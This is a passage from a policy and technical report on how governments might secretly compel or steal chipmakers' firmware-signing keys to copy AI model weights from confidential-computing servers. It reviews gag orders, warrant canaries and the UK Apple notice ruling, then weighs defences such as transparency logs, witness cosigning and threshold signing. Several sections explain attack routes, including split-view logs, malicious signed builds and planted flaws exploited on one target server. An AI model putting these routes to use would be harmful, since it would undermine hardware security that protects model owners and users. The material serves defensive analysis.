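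None of these leaks is evidence of a state operation. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website after the breach and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in it. But anyone, including a state's hackers, could have used the published keys.

### The disputed Supermicro implants

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards at factories in China that made them for Supermicro, an American company. Citing unnamed officials and company insiders, it said the chips gave attackers a way into the servers and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

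Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced a specimen of the alleged chip that independent researchers could examine.

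Supermicro's denial could have been sincere but wrong, since a manufacturer may not know what a subcontractor has done. That would not explain the denials from Apple and Amazon, because Bloomberg reported that both companies had found the chips themselves and told the authorities. Either their denials or that part of the report must be false.

The lack of a specimen also counts against the allegation more than the lack of a public case counts against secret signing orders. A signature can disappear when a file is deleted, but an extra chip stays on the board until somebody removes it, and the report described altered boards at many companies. However, the affected companies or investigators may have kept all of them.

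*The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) treats the method as a realistic threat even if nobody can verify the story. Chip companies can have more than 16,000 suppliers. In 2011, American government investigators set up a fictitious company and asked dealers for parts with invented part numbers. They received at least 40 offers from China and obtained fake parts from several sellers.

Tampering inside a chip would be harder to find than an extra chip beside it. Investigators can take a processor apart under an electron microscope and compare it with a trusted design, but this damages or destroys the processor and costs too much to do widely. A circuit licensed from another company may have no trusted version to compare it with. Levine concludes that no test can show for certain whether somebody has altered a chip.

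### Telling a stolen key from a compelled signature

A chip that checks a signature gets the same result whether the vendor or a thief used the key, so the customer sees no difference. A vendor that discovers a theft, however, has reason to warn customers and replace the key, while one that signed under orders still has sole control of its key but may not be free to block the build it signed.

A stolen key sometimes cannot be replaced. Computers released before a Boot Guard leak will keep accepting the leaked key because their owners cannot change the hash in the hardware. In October 2026 Keystone, a maker of cryptocurrency storage devices, announced that an attacker had stolen the key its devices use to prove they are genuine. The key cannot approve payments, but a counterfeit containing it would pass the company's online check. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets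 After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) explains that the firmware can write the key only once, so the company decided to destroy its unsold stock. Keystone found the break-in on 20 October and could not rule out that a device delivered after that date was counterfeit, even if the device passed the check.

Blocking a single malicious build is easier, because a vendor or customer can require a newer version. But a thief who has the signing key can sign another malicious build with a higher version number.

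Companies also neglect revocations that are technically possible. SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) reported that computers still accepted eleven outdated startup programs with exploitable flaws because nobody had specifically revoked them. The Hacker News's *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) described attackers using similar unrevoked programs against diplomatic networks in Central Asia. Malicious activity may therefore carry a valid signature even when nobody has stolen a key or compelled a vendor.

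An investigator would need the vendor's signing records to explain a malicious build. If the vendor reliably logs every use of its key, a build with no entry suggests that somebody copied the key. If the build has an entry, the vendor may have obeyed an order, a bribed employee may have approved the build, or intruders may have altered the source code before an ordinary release, as they did at Juniper.

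A vendor that willingly signed malicious firmware for a state could also leave the signature out of its log and later blame thieves. If it had instead given the state its signing key, the state's signatures would look exactly like a thief's, and only a witness or a record of the handover could establish whether the key had been stolen. An investigator who had the firmware but no access to the vendor would probably never find out whether the vendor had cooperated.

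### Protecting signing keys from thieves

The standard way to protect a signing key is to keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. AMD keeps its root key in one. Staff send the module a firmware image or its hash and receive a signature, but they cannot read the key. An intruder who copies every file on the company's network should therefore not obtain the key.

Many firmware companies have been less careful. Matrosov and Pagani found private keys stored without encryption or behind easily guessed passwords. About 10% of the 80,000 firmware images they examined used keys never meant for finished products, including some labelled "DO NOT TRUST". They recommend hardware security modules, which would probably have kept the MSI keys out of the stolen archive and the Clevo keys out of the update package. A module at headquarters would not fully protect a key like Keystone's,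 because every device contains a copy.

Using several keys across its devices limits the damage if one is stolen, but gives the company more keys to protect. The researchers counted seven different master keys for the startup checks on Acer's computers since 2021, and 178 on Lenovo's.

An intruder who takes over a computer that is allowed to request signatures can still get them from the module. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve each signature. For example, the module might sign a build only after three of five designated employees have each inserted a smartcard and entered a code. An intelligence service would then have to deceive or recruit three people rather than one, and each of them could ask what the build was for.

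These controls protect the company from outsiders and disloyal employees, but not from its own management. If executives decide to obey an order, they can tell three cardholders to approve the build. The module will sign it, because it checks who approved a request, not what the firmware does. The ban on exporting the key does not help when the state wants only a signature. If the state also wants the key, it might be able to get it from a backup. The company may have one, since losing its only copy would leave it unable to update its chips. The people who can restore that backup to a replacement module might also be able to load it into one that the state controls.

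Requiring three approvals increases the number of people who know about the order, and a cardholder who understood the build might refuse to approve it. A refusal could delay the signature, but management could give the card to somebody else.

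## Gag orders, warrant canaries and what a vendor may disclose

An employee who refuses to approve a malicious build may still be forbidden to tell anyone about it. Secret demands usually come with a gag order, so in the single-server case the AI company might never learn of a demand from its chipmaker. American law has several kinds of gag order, with different exceptions and time limits. Britain has one broad ban on disclosure, and its government refused to confirm that any company had received a notice until a tribunal overruled it in November 2026. Some companies try to warn customers with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that they have received no secret order. They stop publishing it if they receive one.

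### American gag orders

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a communications company without asking a judge. Criminal investigators who demand data under the Stored Communications Act can ask a judge for a delayed-notice order, which forbids the provider to tell the customer or anyone else about the demand. FISA orders and Section 702 directives require a company to help in a way that keeps the surveillance secret.

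| | National security letter | Delayed-notice order | FISA order or directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for secrecy | A senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may harm national security, an investigation, diplomacy or somebody's safety | A judge finds reason to believe that notice would endanger somebody, prompt flight, destroy evidence or seriously harm an investigation | The statute requires secrecy in every case |
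| Whom the company may tell | Staff it needs in order to comply, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI permits | Whoever the order allows, usually including a lawyer | Staff it needs in order to comply, and lawyers, under security rules |
| How long it lasts | Until the FBI lifts it; the FBI reviews it three years after the full investigation began and when the investigation closes | As long as the judge decides; Justice Department policy is normally to ask for a year at most | No fixed end |
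| How to challenge it | Object, and the government must apply to a court within 30 days | Ask the court to lift or change it | Petition the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |

A national security letter could not make a chipmaker sign anything, because it covers only basic records such as a subscriber's name and calling history. But courts have closely examined the gag order that can come with it. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the gag provisions against a challenge by the phone company CREDO and the internet company Cloudflare. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that the restriction goes no further than necessary.

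Delayed-notice orders used to last much longer. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, it said that in 18 months courts had forbidden it to discuss more than 2,500 demands, and that about two thirds of the orders had no end date. The department adopted its one-year policy in 2017, and Microsoft dropped the case.

Challenging a gag order does not suspend the demand that comes with it. In January 2023, Twitter (now X) received a warrant for data from Donald Trump's account, along with a 180-day gag order. It withheld the data while it contested the gag order, and the judge fined it $350,000. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld both the gag order and the fine. A chipmaker that was secretly ordered to sign firmware, and objected only to the secrecy, might therefore have to sign before its objection was resolved. The same appeals court limited gag orders in 2025,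 ruling that a judge cannot approve one in advance for prosecutors to attach to later subpoenas.

A company that only sells chips is probably outside the laws on national security letters and delayed notice, since both apply to communications and computing providers. The All Writs Act does not itself impose secrecy, although a judge can seal the case and may order the company to keep quiet. Under FISA's Title I, which can reach any "other specified person", the order includes a duty of secrecy. FISA is therefore the law most likely to silence a chipmaker, and the silence could last for years. Yahoo contested a directive in 2007 and 2008, but the government did not let it say so until 2013. The lapse of Section 702 has not released companies from secrecy about directives they received before it.

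### What a transparency report can say

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which count the demands they receive from governments. Since 2015, a federal law has let companies under a national security gag report how many national security demands they receive, but only in bands. A company that reports one combined total for national security letters and FISA demands can use bands of 100, but the report must cover a year that ended at least a year earlier. A company that reports every six months must use wider bands of 250 for a combined total, or 500 or 1,000 if it separates letters from FISA demands.

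Every scale starts at zero, so a company reports "0–99" whether it received one order or 99. A company that has never received an order can say so, because it has nothing to keep secret. In the more detailed reports, a company must also wait 540 days before including the first FISA order concerning a new product or service. The reports give a range for the number of demands but don't describe them. If a chipmaker that also rents out computing received an order to sign malicious firmware, that order would add one to a total made up mostly of requests for account data.

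Twitter tried to publish more exact numbers. It gave the FBI a draft report in April 2014, the FBI replied that some of the figures were classified, and Twitter sued that October. In March 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland*, again applying strict scrutiny. After reading classified evidence, the court accepted that foreign adversaries could learn from exact figures which services the government was and was not watching. It also held that the government did not have to provide the quick court review that the Constitution requires of traditional censorship schemes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in January 2024.

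The court's reasoning would apply strongly to a chipmaker. A social network receives many demands, so an adversary learns little from one more, but a first FISA order to a company with no user accounts would suggest that the government wanted the company's technical help.

### The British ban and the policy of saying nothing

A company that receives a British technical capability notice, and its staff, must not reveal the notice's existence or contents to anyone without the Home Secretary's permission. Courts can enforce this ban abroad only where they could enforce the notice itself. If AMD's American parent announced that it had received a notice about hacking, it would break British law, but the Home Secretary could not get an injunction under section 255 to stop the announcement.

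The government has its own policy of neither confirming nor denying that a notice exists. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) traces this policy for interception back to the nineteenth century and explains that it works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied false reports and declined to comment on true ones, each refusal to comment would confirm the report.

In Apple's case, the policy began to fail in court in April 2025. Singh and Johnson, the judges who first heard the matter, refused to let the Home Secretary keep secret even what they called the "bare details of the case", including the names of the parties. The policy held for longer under freedom of information law. When somebody requested information about the reported notice, the Home Office would not confirm or deny that it held any, and the information regulator accepted that answer in ICO's *Secretary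 of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 5 February.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal still planned to avoid the question of whether Apple had a notice by hearing the campaign groups' claim on "assumed facts", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In this procedure, lawyers argue in public about how the law would apply if certain allegations were true, and the judges then apply their conclusions to the real facts in secret. The tribunal also used it after the Snowden leaks.

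### Why the tribunal confirmed Apple's notice

The tribunal heard the argument about confirmation on 17 September 2026. It divided the hearing into three parts, according to its judgment of 19 November ([2026] UKIPTrib 9). Anyone could attend the first. The judges excluded the campaign groups from the second, and both the groups and Apple from the third. Jason Beer, a lawyer instructed by the tribunal, argued on behalf of those excluded.

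The tribunal's rules absolutely forbid it to disclose anything that would damage national security. In April 2025 it had said that it must accept the Home Secretary's assessment of such damage unless the assessment was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. But according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the judges held that a minister's view deserves this respect only so far as the court can have "confidence without reservation" in it.

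The evidence did not inspire that confidence. A Home Office witness said that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, but The Times and the Financial Times had quoted government sources discussing it. The Home Office replied that it had investigated and found no source, but gave the tribunal no details of its investigations. It also produced no assessment of whether the disclosures the tribunal allowed in April 2025 had done harm.

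Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The judges also noted that the government had let Apple brief senior American officials. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, and that Google's chatbot would supply the answer. An adversary would therefore learn nothing useful from official confirmation.

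The judges found that the Home Secretary's argument depended on a consistency that the government had already abandoned. They did not claim to understand national security better than she did. According to Keenan and Basri, this was the first time a British court or tribunal had confirmed the existence of a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

Liberty (2026), one of the groups that brought the claim, welcomed the ruling because the case can now proceed on actual facts. The judges agreed, however, that publishing the notice's contents and all the evidence would damage national security, and they put further details in separate judgments that the public cannot read. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they will decide which details to release after the parties exchange evidence. Stanciuc writes that the tribunal can decide two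 of Apple's five grounds entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

The ruling would not help a chipmaker whose notice had never leaked. Confirming such a notice would tell adversaries something new, and the Home Secretary could truthfully say that officials had said nothing about it. The government can also avoid confirming a notice by withdrawing or settling the case, an option the tribunal has noted, according to Martin.

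Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, argued more broadly to Martin that a notice that could take an encryption service away from millions of people is unlike a live operation and should not have the same secrecy. That argument would support disclosing a notice that made a chipmaker keep a standing procedure for signing official firmware, since the procedure would affect everybody who relied on the chips. It would help the AI company in the single-server case much less, because a build for one machine is a live operation.

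In Australia, disclosing a technical assistance request, technical assistance notice or technical capability notice without authorisation carries up to five years in prison, but a company may publish the total number it received over a period of at least six months. China's National Intelligence Law requires everyone to keep secret what they learn about intelligence work, and it makes no exception for publishing totals.

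### The argument for warrant canaries

After Congress expanded the FBI's access to library records in 2001, the librarian Jessamyn West proposed a sign saying that the FBI had not been there and advising readers to watch for the sign's removal. Technology companies later adopted the idea.

1. A gag order forbids a company to disclose that it has received a demand. A company that stops publishing a statement has disclosed nothing, because silence is not speech.
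2. Once a demand arrives, the old statement is false, and a court cannot compel a company to lie.
3. The company may therefore remove the statement, and readers may draw their own conclusion.

The first step conflicts with the canary's purpose. A canary only works if readers understand its removal as a message, and in that case the company has arguably disclosed the order. American courts treat conduct as expression when someone intends a message that the audience is likely to understand, and a signal arranged in advance fits that description well. The British government also assumes that silence can reveal something when it refuses to confirm or deny notices. A defender of canaries could answer that judges should read a gag narrowly because it restricts speech, and that a company may drop a sentence from a web page for many reasons. This is a decent legal defence, but readers cannot learn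 much from a removal that has many possible explanations.

The second step has more support. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and in 1977 it held that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto on his number plate. It has since applied similar protection to compelled statements of fact. Forcing a company to publish a statement it knows to be false, when customers rely on that statement, would go further than any of the orders in those cases.

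But the government can overcome the protection against compelled speech by passing strict scrutiny, and in *Twitter v. Garland* national security was a good enough reason to restrict speech. A judge might order something that seems milder than ordering a lie, such as leaving an existing web page unchanged until the gag expires. A dated canary resists this better, because the company would have to write a new false statement at each renewal. A judge who doubted the power to compel the statement could still punish the company afterwards for removing the canary.

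No American court has published a decision on whether removing a canary violates a gag order. The nearest ruling, *Twitter v. Garland*, is discouraging. A company that has received any national security demand must use the official reporting bands, so it cannot safely announce that it has received none of a particular type.

A 2015 Australian law on warrants for journalists' phone and internet records forbids anyone to disclose the existence "or non-existence" of such a warrant. The secrecy offence for assistance and capability notices also covers disclosing that a notice does or does not exist. A chipmaker that falls under the Australian Act could therefore commit an offence by publishing a canary about those notices, even if it had never received a notice.

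### What happened to real canaries

Apple's first transparency report, in November 2013, stated that the company had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which then let the government demand business records for intelligence investigations. The statement was missing from its next reports, and journalists noticed in September 2014. Some took this to mean that Apple had received an order. The omission could also have resulted from Justice Department rules introduced in January 2014, under which a company that reported its orders in the permitted numerical ranges could not also make a statement about one type of order. Apple never explained why it removed the statement.

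Reddit, the discussion website, published a broader canary in January 2015, saying that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. Its next report, in March 2016, omitted the statement. When users asked about this, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that he had "been advised not to say anything one way or the other". His reply was more suggestive than Apple's silence, but users still did not learn what the government had asked for, whose data it wanted, or whether Reddit had complied.

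In early 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and several partners set up Canary Watch, a website that tracked warrant canaries. It began with 11 and was following almost 70 a year later. The organisers closed it in May 2016. Companies worded and formatted their canaries differently, so software could not monitor them reliably. Some companies also changed a canary or missed a date for innocent reasons, and observers could not tell those cases from real warnings.

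A calculation with invented figures shows how much damage careless lapses do. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of receiving a secret order in a given year. If one arrives, it removes the canary 70% of the time, and if none arrives, it lets the canary lapse by mistake 5% of the time. The chance that a missing canary signals an order is

(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 22%

so nearly four alarms in five would be false. Cutting the rate of careless lapses to 0.5% would raise the figure to about 74%. A company that wanted people to trust its canary would therefore have to renew it very punctually.

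### Why a canary tells a chipmaker's customers little

A warrant canary covers only the demands its wording describes. Apple's and Reddit's canaries referred to demands for information. A chipmaker could have copied Reddit's wording, signed malicious firmware under an All Writs Act order, and left the canary in place without lying, because it had received no classified request for user information.

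A vendor that helped without an order, such as a chipmaker hoping for an export licence, could still truthfully publish a statement that it had received no secret orders. RSA says it did not know that Dual_EC_DRBG was flawed, and a canary about legal demands would not have covered its contract.

The person who writes the canary may not know about an order either. Section 702 defines a provider to include a company's employees, and Chinese law can require an individual engineer to help the state and hide it from their employer. A spokesperson at headquarters would then renew the canary in good faith. Canaries are also slow. If a company renews its canary each January and is compelled to sign a build in February, its customers would have no warning until the following January, long after the state had copied the model weights.

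A canary also works only once. If a chipmaker that rents out computing power received an ordinary FISA demand about one cloud customer, it would have to remove its canary. It would then have no way to signal a later demand for its signature.

A chipmaker could fix some of this with better wording, such as a statement that it has never signed firmware it did not publish. That would cover orders, contracts and favours. The statement would be only as reliable as the company's knowledge of what happens in its own signing room, and a judge might still treat removing the statement as a disclosure.

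### Other ways to signal

Withdrawing a product can be a more convincing signal, because a company is unlikely to give up a popular feature through carelessness. The Record reported that Apple did not confirm why it had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection in Britain, and that the law would have forbidden it to confirm the reason if that reason was a notice. People understood anyway, mainly because the Washington Post had reported the notice earlier that month. Ladar Levison closed Lavabit in 2013, saying he could not explain the events behind his decision. A chipmaker has fewer opportunities to signal this way, because an order for one signature requires no visible change to any product, and withdrawing a product after signing would not protect the customer.

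A legal challenge can also alert the public. The tribunal published a listing for Apple's first hearing without naming the parties, and its April 2025 ruling identified Apple and the subject of the claim. But a company has to contest the demand first, and American surveillance cases can stay secret for years.

A gag order can stop a company from asking legislators to question officials on its behalf. Apple asked the British government for permission to discuss its case in Washington. According to a letter from two members of Congress, which Carmichael and colleagues quote, Britain let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but forbade it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress. Computer Weekly reported that the tribunal had already said in 2025 that it had no power to grant such permission. The government that imposed the gag thus chose to let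 Apple brief the US administration, with which Britain was negotiating, and to keep the details from legislators who might have objected in public.

Legislators have sometimes helped to end a company's silence. In December 2023 Senator Wyden revealed that governments were demanding records of phone notifications from Apple and Google, after his office received a tip the previous year. Apple said the US government had prohibited it from sharing any information about the practice, and that it would now include such demands in its transparency reports. Many governments had made those demands to two companies with billions of users. A legislator would need a similar tip to learn about a demand involving firmware for a single server, and far fewer people could give one.

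## Technical measures against a secretly compelled signature

A gag order stops a chipmaker from warning its customers, but the chipmaker can design its products in advance so that a secret signature does not work. Some designs require every signed build to be made public before a chip or a customer will accept it. Others require approval from a second party, preferably one that the government giving the order cannot compel. Engineers developed most of these designs for websites, phones and cloud software, and they are harder to apply to chip firmware.

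### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record of signed software to which its operator can add entries but not change or remove them undetected. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the eventual aim that browsers would refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log them all. A log for firmware could work as follows:

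1. The vendor signs a build and sends its hash to the log.
2. The log's operator adds the hash as a new entry. Software hashes the entries together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until it reaches a single root hash that depends on every entry. The operator signs this root.
3. The vendor ships the build with a proof of inclusion, which contains the other hashes needed to get from that entry to the root. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20.
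4. The chip, or the customer who receives its attestation report, recalculates the root, checks the operator's signature, and refuses the build if either is wrong.
5. Outsiders download the log, confirm that each new root extends the last one, and look for entries that match no published build.

A chip can enforce this at startup only if the check is in the read-only code that runs first, because a malicious build could replace a check in updatable firmware. A chipmaker could therefore add the check to new processors but not to those already in servers.

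A customer can check the firmware through attestation if the attestation report identifies it exactly. AMD's report does not, because it gives only version numbers for AMD's own firmware. Adding a hash would not be enough, because malicious firmware could report the hash of the published build instead of its own. A better design would have the read-only code measure the firmware and derive the attestation key from the measurement. A malicious build would then have a different key, and the vendor would have to issue a certificate for it.

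In the single-server case, the chipmaker would have to leave a public entry for a build that no other customer had received. The entry might not protect the AI company, since the state could copy the weights long before anyone asked about the build. But a state that wanted to keep the theft secret might not take the risk.

### A log operator under orders

A government that can compel a chipmaker may also be able to compel the log's operator. The operator could then present a split view, showing the AI company's server a log that includes the malicious build and showing everyone else one without it. For website certificates, an attacker needs the cooperation or stolen keys of only one certificate issuer and two logs. Many of these organisations are American, according to *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a 2016 post on Princeton CITP's blog.

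Users can detect a split view by comparing the roots they have received. But an attacker who controls the victim's network can block the comparison, and malicious firmware can switch it off. As Sachde points out, browsers do not even confirm that every certificate is in the log whose operator promised to include it, so they have to trust the operators.

Running the log inside a TEE does not by itself ensure that everyone sees the same records. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) explains that two log services can run the correct software and both pass attestation while holding different records. In the paper's system, which logs the data leaving an AI service, each log generates its own key pair inside its TEE. Users check that the log they read has the same key as the log the AI service writes to. This design assumes that the TEE's manufacturer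 is honest, so a log meant to expose a compelled chipmaker would need to run on another manufacturer's chips.

### Witness cosigning

Syta, Tamas and colleagues proposed in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) that devices refuse a signed statement unless many independent witnesses have signed it too. A chipmaker would build the witnesses' public keys into its chips along with its own. The witnesses might be other companies, civil liberties groups, large customers or foreign governments.

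Attaching thousands of separate signatures to each build would be slow, so the system, called CoSi, combines them into one. Each witness has a private key x and a public key Gˣ, and nobody can practically work out x from Gˣ.

1. The vendor announces a build. Each witness picks a random secret v and sends back Gᵛ.
2. The vendor multiplies these values together to get V, then hashes V with the build to get a number c.
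3. Each witness that accepts the build returns v − cx.
4. The vendor adds up the replies to get R. The collective signature consists of c and R.

To verify the signature, a device multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get X and calculates Gᴿ × Xᶜ. The private keys cancel out, which leaves V, so hashing the result with the build should give c again. The device can do this without a network connection, so isolating the server does not defeat the check.

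The signature is about 100 bytes. Signing with 8,192 witnesses took about two seconds on average, with a simulated round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between witnesses. The researchers tested up to 33,825 witnesses by running many on each of 32 machines. Collecting signatures individually became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency log took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

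Witnesses usually cannot tell whether a build contains a backdoor, but they can notice when a vendor asks them to sign two different builds with the same version number. If the vendor gives the malicious build its own number, they can notice that nobody has released that version. Princeton CITP gives the examples of an iPhone system labelled "11.2.1fbi" and a less obvious "11.2.1.1".

To steal the weights from the single server, the state would have to compel or corrupt enough witnesses, in several countries, to supply the number of approvals the chip requires. Otherwise the chipmaker would have to show the witnesses the build. But if the witnesses' computers approve every build automatically, the state could have a usable signature within seconds and the weights soon afterwards. To prevent the theft and not just record it, the witnesses would have to withhold approval until somebody had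 inspected the build.

### Apple's log for AI servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple keeps a public log of measurements of all the software that runs on the system's servers. Before sending a request, the user's device gets attestations from the servers and encrypts the request only to those whose measurements match a logged release. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or when relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. The images include startup code and the firmware of Apple's security processor.

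Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools to verify that the log is consistent, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

Apple also tries to stop attackers from singling out a user. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the request carries no personal identifier that Apple's equipment could use to send it to a compromised server. This would protect prompts better than model weights, because an attacker who wants the weights can target any server that holds them.

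A government could still order Apple to log a malicious image, which researchers might have to wait 90 days to examine. Apple also signs the phone software that checks the log, so a government could instead ask for a special version of that software, which the server log would not record.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists all the Google hardware in the system. In the single-server case, a public list like this would be better than a customer's private list of known chips, because others could see if the state added its own machine. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the expansion was still a preview.

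Other cloud companies have adopted parts of this approach. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the log behind Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service for mobile devices. IOActive assessed Microsoft's log for signed software in *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025). Amazon publishes the source code of the firmware inside its customers' virtual machines, so outsiders can rebuild it and compare the result with attestation reports, according to the blog post *Transparency has value*.

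A cloud company's log of its own software does not show what a chipmaker has signed. AMD published source code for its SEV firmware in 2023, and Intel publishes the source code of its TDX module. Published source code helps reviewers, but an AMD processor will still run a signed build that AMD has never published.

### Reproducible builds

Publishing source code helps only if people can confirm that the signed firmware came from it. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A few experts can compile the source and publish the resulting measurement for everyone else.

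Reproducible builds are still rare for software that runs inside TEEs. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 such projects and found that only 27 provided both source code and an official build or measurement to compare with. The researchers reproduced the measurements of ten, but needed unpublished information from the developers for three of those. Many of the obstacles were mundane, such as a compiler inserting the date into the file. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said that reproducibility was not a priority.

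*Transparency has value* doubts that projects can keep their builds reproducible for long, because updated tools tend to introduce differences. It favours compiling inside a trusted execution environment, which attests to the source and tools it used. Customers would again have to trust a chipmaker.

In the single-server case, a reproducible build would reveal malicious firmware only if an expert had a copy of the firmware or a reliable measurement of it. It would stop the chipmaker from hiding malicious code in a release whose published source looked clean, but the chipmaker could still sign a separate build in secret.

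### Splitting the power to sign

A witness confirms that a vendor's signature is public. A vendor could go further and give up the ability to sign alone. In threshold signing, several parties hold shares of one private key, and a set number of them, such as three of five, must cooperate to produce a signature, which they can do without assembling the whole key. The parties should also generate the key jointly, since a vendor that created it and then divided it could keep a copy.

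Syta and colleagues write that such arrangements usually involve three to ten parties, and the version they tested became impractical beyond about 32. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, uses a simpler form of shared control. Its software accepts a list of the network's relays only if a majority of nine directory servers has signed it.

For a chipmaker, the other parties would have to be independent organisations abroad, because a foreign subsidiary would probably obey a parent company that was under orders. Each party would also need to examine builds before approving them, or the state could obtain that party's signature by describing the malicious build as a routine update.

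If the signing key were split among parties in several countries, an American order for a single server would fail unless enough of the foreign parties agreed to sign or were deceived into signing. But governments do cooperate. Swiss intelligence, for example, tolerated the Crypto AG operation. Splitting the key would also let the foreign parties block ordinary patches. If three of five parties had to sign, any three could block a fix for a flaw their governments were exploiting.

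### Keys that only the chip knows

A vendor cannot hand over a device secret it has never had. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) recommends physical unclonable functions, circuits that turn tiny manufacturing differences between chips into a key. The manufacturer cannot predict or control these differences. The chip regenerates the key whenever it starts, so it holds no stored copy that someone could read. Heat and voltage affect the result, so the chip has to correct small errors. Many small connected devices already use such circuits.

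This would remove the simplest demand in the single-server case, a demand for the provisioning secret Intel keeps for each processor. But the vendor could still sign malicious firmware, or certify a key the state had generated on its own computer. A public log of certificates would expose the false certificate if the AI company's key service refused any certificate missing from the log. Customers would still have to trust that the chip contained the advertised circuit and no hidden way to read its key.

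### Updates that need the owner's consent

Benlog's *On Apple and the FBI* (2016) predicted that Apple would redesign the most sensitive parts of the iPhone's software so that they would accept an update only after the user unlocked the phone or the phone erased the user's data. Under that design, Apple's signature alone would not have helped the FBI get into a locked phone.

It is less clear whose consent a rented server should require. The cloud provider owns the machine, but in the single-server case the state already needs the provider's help. Erasing the server's memory would not protect the weights either, because they would load again after the restart. The company would do better to make its key service stop after any firmware change until an employee approved the new version. That would work only if the attestation report revealed the change.

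According to *Transparency has value*, a cloud provider can restart a confidential virtual machine with different signed firmware without announcing it, and customers cannot opt out. Amazon and Red Hat have developed a way for customers to supply this firmware themselves, but it covers only the virtual machine's startup code, not the processor's own firmware.

### Attestation from two vendors

Customers could also demand attestations from two companies under different governments. Apple says that in Google's data centres, any component that could leak user data if compromised has attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the technologies as Google's Titan security chip, Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. All three companies are American, so one government could serve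 orders on all of them, though more people would know about the orders.

A second vendor's attestation is useful only if that vendor can check the first vendor's component. If the weights pass unencrypted through an Intel processor and then an Nvidia GPU, an honest report from Nvidia does not stop malicious firmware on the Intel processor from copying them. A separate security chip, which a German company such as Infineon could supply, would help more if it read the processor's firmware from storage before startup and reported the hash. An American order to Intel would then not be enough, unless the state loaded the malicious code later or altered the processor itself.

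Flashbots has designed a protocol that combines the chipmaker's attestation with one from the data centre's operator. This would make it harder to pass off a computer elsewhere as the rented server. It would help less if the cloud provider cooperated with the state.

### What a state could still do

The best remaining option for a state may be to put a flaw in the release that everyone receives. The flaw could be an ordinary-looking memory error that is present on every server but that the state exploits only on the AI company's, so the code would not need to check for one serial number. The log would still list the build, the witnesses would still sign it, and anyone could still reproduce it from the published source. The state would have to accept that a researcher might find the flaw or another government might use it first, as happened with Juniper's firewalls.

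A log of software would also fail to reveal altered silicon. Apple takes high-resolution images of its servers' components before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors later checks at the data centre. Apple (2026) also published an Ernst & Young examination of its controls over this process. Publishing chip designs would make altered circuits easier to recognise, though someone would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the design. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists two open-source designs for roots of trust, Caliptra and OpenTitan, among the projects the company uses.

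A state could also attack the checking process. It could order a vendor to replace the log's public key or the list of witnesses, but devices would accept that change only after the existing log and witnesses had recorded it. A build from before the log existed might avoid the check, so chips would have to reject old versions. The AI company should also run its own verifier for attestation reports, because if it relied on the chipmaker's service, the chipmaker could return a false verdict without signing any firmware.

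### How the law treats a vendor that cannot comply in secret

Syta and colleagues compare cosigning to a "Ulysses pact", after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before he could be tempted. A vendor that adopts cosigning gives up the ability to sign secretly before anyone orders it to do so.

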